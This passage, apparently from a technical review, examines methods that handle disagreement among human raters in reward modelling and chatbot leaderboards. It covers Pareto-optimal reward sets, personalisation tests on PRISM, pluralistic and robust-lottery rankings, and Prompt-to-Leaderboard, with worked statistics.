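Imai and colleagues also interpret the learned variance of $\beta$ as a measure of how diverse a data set's preferences are. The variance fell quickly on HH-RLHF, which they treat as a fairly homogeneous control, and stayed higher on the other two data sets. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found a strong effect of conflicting instructions in HH-RLHF. The results are compatible because a conflict over which answer is better need not appear as variation in strength, and neither figure is a general measure of disagreement.

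### Keeping a set of different scoring functions

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, look for a set of scoring functions rather than a single one. They point out that distributional learning gives each answer its own spread of scores without recording which scores come from the same people. If two answers each divide raters evenly, it can't show whether the same half likes both.

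Their algorithm starts with many random candidates and shuffles the votes. It discards every candidate that ranks the answers in the first vote differently from the rater, then does the same for the second vote, and so on until one candidate remains. If a vote would eliminate all the remaining candidates, the algorithm skips it. It repeats the process with new shuffles until the survivors fill a new set, makes small random changes to them, and starts again with that set. Different shuffles put different raters' votes first, so candidates that suit a minority of raters can survive.

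On the jailbreak test with HH-RLHF, the harmful answer scored higher in 25.1% of pairs under the ordinary pooled model, 17.6% under the average score across the resulting set, and 15.0% under the 10th percentile. Agreement with votes on helpfulness was again about 66%. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor, because the candidates differ only in the last layer of an existing reward model.

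The supporting theorem assumes votes without noise, but in real data, a careless vote near the front of a shuffle eliminates every candidate that ranks the two answers correctly. The votes also aren't linked to each other, so a candidate can combine one group's opinion on one pair with another group's opinion on the next.

In simulations, a few votes from one known group were enough to pick a suitable candidate for that group. The groups differed, for example, in which door they preferred in a grid world or whether they valued safety over speed in a robot's movements. The experimenters created these groups, and all members of a group ranked everything identically.

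| Method | Votes linked by rater? | Source of disagreement in the language-model tests | Result against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional learning, cautious reading | No | Two instructions | Prefers the harmful answer in 13–20% of pairs instead of 25% |
| Pareto-optimal learning | No | Two instructions | 15–18% instead of 25% |
| Mixture of heads | No | Three automatic reward functions | Better on two goals, worse on one |
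| Random preference strength | No | Real raters in PRISM and Community Alignment; two instructions in HH-RLHF | Three significant gains and two losses in twelve comparisons |

None of these language-model tests measured a gain for real people whose votes were absent from the training data.

### Tests on real people

The pooled model in *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, provides a baseline for such a test. It was trained on 21,474 comparisons by 1,113 PRISM participants and correctly predicted 64.0% of 5,402 comparisons by 278 other participants. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored about three percentage points lower, so some of its errors came from its own limits rather than from the raters.

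Adapting to each rater could raise the 64% figure by anywhere from 0 to 36 percentage points. The gain would be zero if the remaining errors all come from chance variation in the votes, and 36 points if they all come from raters' stable tastes and the model captures those tastes perfectly.

PRISM is difficult to use for these experiments. According to *Drift* (2025), each participant contributed at most 50 judgements, too few to train a reliable reward model for one person as a standard of comparison. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needs different people to judge the same prompts, but PRISM's design prevents such overlap, so the method can't use the original data directly.

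Other tests select the people or the votes. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a benchmark that keeps 723 PRISM participants and only 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. An AI model selected prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation, and from these the benchmark kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. Such pairs may be controversial, or the two answers may be equally good. Improvement on these pairs would not show how much personalisation helps with ordinary requests.

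The tests in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) include people with many more votes. In a data set of Reddit summaries, 40 raters each labelled about 3,750 pairs. The experimenters trained on half of the raters, used 50 votes from each of the others to adapt the model, and kept a full test set for everyone. These test sets are large enough to measure how well a model fits an individual, but 20 new people are too few to represent a population. In the paper's PRISM test, the 1,287 participants had only six conversations each on average.

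In the follow-up study PRISM-X, returning participants only slightly preferred the model adapted to their own earlier ratings over the one trained on everyone's. Personalisation should have been easier for them than for new users, because their earlier ratings were available.

The Community Alignment dataset would allow a better test, since it has many comparisons from each person and some prompts that many people judged. An experimenter could train a reward model on some people's votes, adapt it to each new person using half of that person's votes, and predict the other half. Repeating the test with the model adapted to someone else's votes would show whether any gain depends on personal taste.

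### When pooling did harm

The clearest harm came from combining votes on different questions. On HH-RLHF, the pooled reward model was less accurate about helpfulness than a specialised one and far more likely to favour harmful answers than one trained only on harmlessness. The harm was milder for film and book reviews, where one model for both tasks scored lower on each than separate models did. In both experiments, the developer could have recorded the instruction or the task, which is simpler and more reliable than inferring it from votes.

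When real raters answered the same kind of question, pooled training usually did about as well as the alternatives. Adapting to individuals brought only a small gain in PRISM-X. On PRISM and Community Alignment, random preference strength made no significant difference with Llama, and its gains with Pythia may depend on how the experimenters set $\beta$. The models in these experiments were much smaller than current chatbots, which may be better at using a person's past votes.

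An average over raters can still hide harm to a small group. When Imai and colleagues tested a pooled DPO model on PRISM and Community Alignment, less common education groups tended to have smaller preference margins, meaning that the model favored their chosen answers over the rejected ones by less in log-probability. Pooling may therefore harm real minorities, but a group that makes up 5% of the 425 test examples has only about 21 of them, so the difference could also be noise. A larger margin also doesn't always mean that the model ranks more pairs correctly, so the share of correctly predicted votes in each group would be a better measure.

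## Tests of alternatives to a single leaderboard

A leaderboard has to publish something that everyone can read, even if its voters disagree. Three proposals replace the pooled order with a ranking that reserves places for large minorities, a set of models with a probability for each, or a separate ranking for every prompt.

### Places for large minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues start from a property called local stability. Treat the top $k$ models as a committee $W_k$. The committee is locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside it,

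$$P(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W_k) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

A weaker version replaces $1/k$ with $\gamma/k$ for some $\gamma$ above 1. A ranking is locally stable if its top $k$ passes this test for every $k$.

The Bradley-Terry top three in the polarised six-model population fails this test, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all three. Moving *f* up to third place makes the top three pass. In the mixed population, the original top three is stable.

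To choose a committee, the algorithm fills half of the places in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a lottery over small committees that is approximately stable, on average, for the users who are not yet satisfied.
2. From the committees in that lottery, choose the one that satisfies the most users. A user judges a committee by its best member, and is satisfied if the chosen one is at least as good as a random draw from the lottery about a quarter of the time or more.
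3. Give the chosen models their places and set the satisfied users aside.

After each round, at most about a quarter of the remaining users are still unsatisfied, while the number of places only halves. Round $t$ therefore has $k/2^t$ places for at most $1/4^{t-1}$ of all users. Among the users satisfied in each round, those who would still prefer a given outside model make up at most $8/k$ of the population in round 1, $4/k$ in round 2, $2/k$ in round 3, and so on, for a total of at most $16/k$. Errors in estimating users' preferences raise this bound slightly.

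This guarantee is trivial for committees of up to 16 models, because $16/k$ is then at least 100%. To build a full ranking, the second algorithm chooses committees of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists the new members of each in turn. This makes the bound four times looser, so it guarantees nothing for the top 64 places. A third algorithm adds one model at a time and has no comparable guarantee.

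A stronger guarantee would give each united group places on the committee in proportion to its size. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if each user ranks only $k$ models, no deterministic method can check whether a committee of $k$ models meets one standard version of this guarantee, however many users take part.

### What the pluralistic ranking asks of users

The number of votes per user grows roughly in proportion to $k$. The site must also choose each pair based on the same user's earlier answers, so the method can't run on an existing log. In one simulated run with 20 models, the second algorithm sampled 39,080 users, with a median of 24 votes per user and a maximum of 95. The third sampled 74,150, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 45. Fewer than 1% of the users in the older Arena log that Gârbacea and colleagues studied had cast at least 25 votes.

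The method also assumes that each user has a fixed ranking and always votes by it. Suppose members of the two opposite camps vote for their real preference only 80% of the time, and the site asks everyone to compare *f* once with each of *a*, *b* and *c*. Someone in the 40% camp chooses *f* all three times with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Only 21% of users then appear to prefer *f* to the whole top three. That is less than a third, so *f* would wrongly seem not to deserve a place. Repeating the questions would correct this mistake but require even more votes from each person.

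### The simulation based on Arena data

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the rankings on users simulated from LMArena's 2025 release. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each category. Each simulated user received one category's ranking with random changes. A parameter $\phi$ set the amount of change, from slight (0.1) to large (0.9).

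The pooled Bradley-Terry ranking failed the stability test at $k = 4$ and 5 when $\phi$ was 0.1, and at $k = 5$ when $\phi$ was 0.5. It passed when $\phi$ was 0.9, because the simulated users no longer formed large blocs. Both new rankings passed at every $k$ and every $\phi$, a far better result than the theory guarantees.

The published category rankings suggest why the pooled order failed. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in two categories that together held about 30% of the simulated users, but sixth overall. That share is enough to break the limits of 25% at $k = 4$ and 20% at $k = 5$. However, the neglected minority mostly wanted an older version of the overall winner, the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the second choice in both categories was already in the overall top two.

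Local stability counts these users as unrepresented because it doesn't account for how strongly they prefer one model to another. With $\phi$ at 0.1, one run of the third algorithm put three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top six. The simulation shows that the algorithms work when blocs exist, but not that Arena's users form such blocs, because the groups were categories of prompts rather than people and every simulated user was consistent by design.

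### A small change in the mix of voters

Maximal lotteries, which give each model a probability such that no rival wins on average, can change abruptly with the population. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, illustrate this with three models and two groups of voters. Every pair splits 80–20 within each group:

- English voters prefer model 1 to both others, and model 2 to model 3;
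- Spanish voters prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

The groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. If 51% of voters are English, model 1 wins 50.6% of the pooled votes against model 3, so it beats both rivals and the lottery always chooses it. If 49% are English, model 1's share falls to 49.4%. Model 3 then beats model 1, which creates a cycle, and the lottery divides nearly all of its probability between those two models.

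Khalaf and colleagues' alternative, the robust lottery, maximises the lowest win rate against any rival over a range of possible populations. A number $\rho$ sets the range. At $\rho = 0$ the population is the one in the data, and the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. At $\rho = 0.1$, up to a tenth of the population may move from some groups to others. At $\rho = 1$ any mix is possible, so the method maximises the win rate in the worst-off group. Solving the example for $\rho = 1$ gives the last row of this table:

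| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest win rate in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, 51% English | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Maximal lottery, 49% English | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 35% |
| Robust lottery, any mix | 67% | 33% | 0% | 40% |

The robust lottery doesn't jump, and it has the best guarantee. But it gives a third of its probability to model 2, although voters in both languages prefer model 1 to model 2 by 80% to 20%. It includes model 2 because model 2 beats model 3, which beats model 1 among Spanish voters. A lottery can therefore have a good guarantee against rivals without offering each group what it likes.

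Pooled Bradley-Terry scores don't jump at the threshold either. The three models' Borda scores are about 65%, 50% and 35% on both sides of it, so their order stays the same.

### Four models in place of one

Khalaf and colleagues ran a test on 37,109 real votes on 23 models from LMArena's 2025 release, grouped by prompt language. English prompts accounted for 71% of the votes, Polish for 13%, Russian for 10% and Chinese for 7%. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery at $\rho = 1$ split its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

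On votes left out of the fit, a larger $\rho$ raised the win rate in the worst-off language and slightly lowered it in the best-off ones. The overall win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on these votes than on the fitted ones at $\rho = 0$ and about 2 points lower at $\rho = 1$, so spreading the probability over several models also made the result less dependent on chance. The exact list of four models is less certain, because o3 was one of the main models to gain probability when the experimenters resampled the votes.

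The HUMAINE data gave a similar result with 15 models and voters grouped by ethnicity. Worst-off groups gained and the best-off lost a little.

The evidence that languages disagree about particular models is weaker. Khalaf and colleagues highlight five pairs of models for which two votes in different languages would often come from language groups whose majorities preferred different models. In the most extreme pair, most English voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while most voters in each of the other three languages preferred Gemini. But that comparison uses only 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. Even if all 23 models were equally good, the English majority would differ by chance from the majorities in all three other languages on about one pair in eight, or about 32 of the 253 pairs.

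### Who picks the groups

The analyst chooses the groups. Khalaf and colleagues grouped LMArena voters by language because the release contains no other information about them. For HUMAINE they also tried political affiliation, and the method doesn't determine which grouping is right. It also doesn't protect a minority within a group, so a split among English speakers that is unrelated to any recorded label would leave the lottery unchanged.

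At $\rho = 1$ a group's size no longer matters, so the Chinese votes count as much as the English ones despite being a tenth as many. The Chinese win rates are also the noisiest, with a standard error of 16 points at about 10 votes per pair, so the group that looks worst off may only look that way by chance. The experimenters reduce this problem by adding a small constant to every count, which pulls extreme win rates towards 50%.

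Khalaf and colleagues offer a formula for choosing $\rho$ when only the group sizes are uncertain. For four groups, 37,109 votes and 95% confidence, it gives about 0.025. Sampling error in the mix of voters therefore justifies only a small $\rho$. A value near 1 needs another reason, such as an expected change in who uses the models or a judgement that every group deserves a minimum.

### A ranking for every prompt

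Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, let the scores depend on the prompt instead of the voter. Their system takes a prompt $z$ and returns a score $\theta_i(z)$ for each chatbot $i$, so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid z) = \sigma\big(\theta_i(z) - \theta_j(z)\big)$$

"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" replaces the output layer of a small language model with one that returns 130 scores for each prompt, one per chatbot. It trains the model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to maximize the predicted probability of those votes. To rank chatbots for a company or a person, the system predicts the win rates between each pair of chatbots on each of that user's past prompts, averages them across the prompts, and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the averages.

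The main advantage is that votes on one prompt help rank chatbots on similar prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable separate ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concern the database language SQL, so a separate SQL ranking would require roughly a million votes in total. Their system came close to a category's own ranking by averaging over 100 to 250 prompts, without new votes on those prompts. But the initial training requires a very large log of votes, and the system can't score a new chatbot until people have voted on it and the developers have retrained the system.

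On 41,507 votes it had not seen, the system predicted the results better than the pooled ranking did. Its improvement over the pooled ranking was several times as large as the pooled ranking's improvement over a coin toss.

In a live test in January 2025, four versions of the system competed on Chatbot Arena, each passing every prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. All four finished above the best single chatbot available to them, which had 1364 points. The best version reached 1389, a lead that corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. This probably overstates the gain a little, since 1389 is the best of four noisy results. In each contestant's weakest category of prompts, the lead grew to 51 points, a win rate of about 57%.

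### When two users disagree about the same prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard gives people with opposite tastes the same ranking for the same prompt, so a 60% win rate remains ambiguous within each prompt. Frick and colleagues call rankings based on a person's past prompts personalised, but these adapt to what the person asks about, so two people with identical prompts get identical rankings even if their tastes are opposite.

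Some tastes show in the prompt, for example when someone asks for a brief answer. The system can also pick up the tastes of people who tend to write a certain kind of prompt. It cannot distinguish these tastes from differences in how well the chatbots do the task.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, try to estimate how much more a site could gain by knowing the user. Using 115,396 English-language Arena votes, they fitted a model in which users differ in how much they value accuracy, length, tables, links and other features of an answer. They then simulated users and predicted how often each would prefer the chosen answer to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the comparison.

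| How the site chooses among ten models | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| From the prompt, before any model answers | 50% |
| From the prompt and all ten answers | 54% |
| From 40 past choices by the user, before any model answers | 53% |
| From the user's exact tastes, the prompt and all ten answers | 65% |

The 50% in the first row seems to conflict with the success of Frick and colleagues' contestants, but the methods differ. Fradkin and colleagues predicted the features of each model's answer from the prompt, and those features vary a lot even when one model answers the same prompt twice. The live test is stronger evidence that a prompt can help, because it used real votes.

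The 65% is harder to interpret because Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as independent and, as they acknowledge, can't separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's taste between votes. If much of the variation comes from such changes, learning a user's tastes will help less than the table suggests.

Much of the predicted gain doesn't require different models. Using full knowledge of the user's tastes to choose among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 61%, and telling Gemini what the user likes gave 68% on a smaller set of prompts. The second figure depends heavily on the estimated taste for links, which the statistical model gives credit for whether or not they work.

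### Separate rankings and a pooled score for a stated population

A site could also publish one ordinary ranking for each group, or keep a single score and state whose opinion it represents. HUMAINE does the latter when it weights groups by their share in the census.

| What the site publishes | Votes it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ranking | Several per user, on pairs chosen in light of earlier answers | Assumes consistent users; no guarantee near the top |
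| Robust lottery | Group labels, and enough votes on each pair in every group | Depends on the analyst's groups; small groups are noisy |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard | A very large log with prompts | Averages users who disagree about the same prompt |
| Separate group rankings | Group labels and thousands of votes per group | Many noisy lists; hides splits within groups |
| Pooled score for a stated population | Group labels, if the voters differ from that population | Hides all disagreement |

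Unlike the robust lottery and the pluralistic ranking, separate rankings show which group prefers which model, so a reader who belongs to a group can act on the result. A robust lottery may include a model that suits Polish prompts, but it doesn't show that Polish speakers should use that model. The portfolios of rankings proposed by Moondra and colleagues have a similar gap, since readers must work out which ranking applies to them.

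### The case for keeping a pooled score

A pooled score gives each model a single number, works even when raters are anonymous and vote only once, and predicts the result of any pairing. It is also more precise than separate scores for each group, because dividing the votes equally among four groups doubles every standard error.

Whether a group is better served by its own ranking depends on how far its true scores differ from the pooled ones. With $m$ votes per model, a separate score has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{m}$ Elo points. If a group's scores typically differ from the pooled scores by $d$ points, its own ranking is closer to the truth only when this error is smaller than $d$. For a leaderboard of 50 models, ignoring the small error in the pooled scores, that requires:

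| Typical difference between group and pooled scores | Votes per model | Votes in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 25 points | 190 | 4,800 |
| 50 points | 48 | 1,200 |

Frick and colleagues' figure of 3,000 to 5,000 votes is close to the middle row. Below these numbers, members of a group would do better to use the pooled ranking than their group's own, even if their tastes differ from everyone else's. Partial pooling, as in HUMAINE, can improve on both by moving each group's scores away from the pooled ones only as far as the votes justify.

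The pooled order is the Borda order, and a model's pooled Borda score is the weighted average of its scores in the groups, provided that every pair has the same mix of voters. In that case, if every group's Borda order places X above Y, the pooled order does too. The choice of population then matters only for pairs on which the groups disagree.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that a robust lottery always chooses a model that loses to no rival in any group and beats each rival in at least one group. This supports publishing a single winner when groups agree, although that winner may not have the highest Bradley-Terry score. In the earlier 51–49 example, A beats both rivals but has the second-highest Bradley-Terry score.
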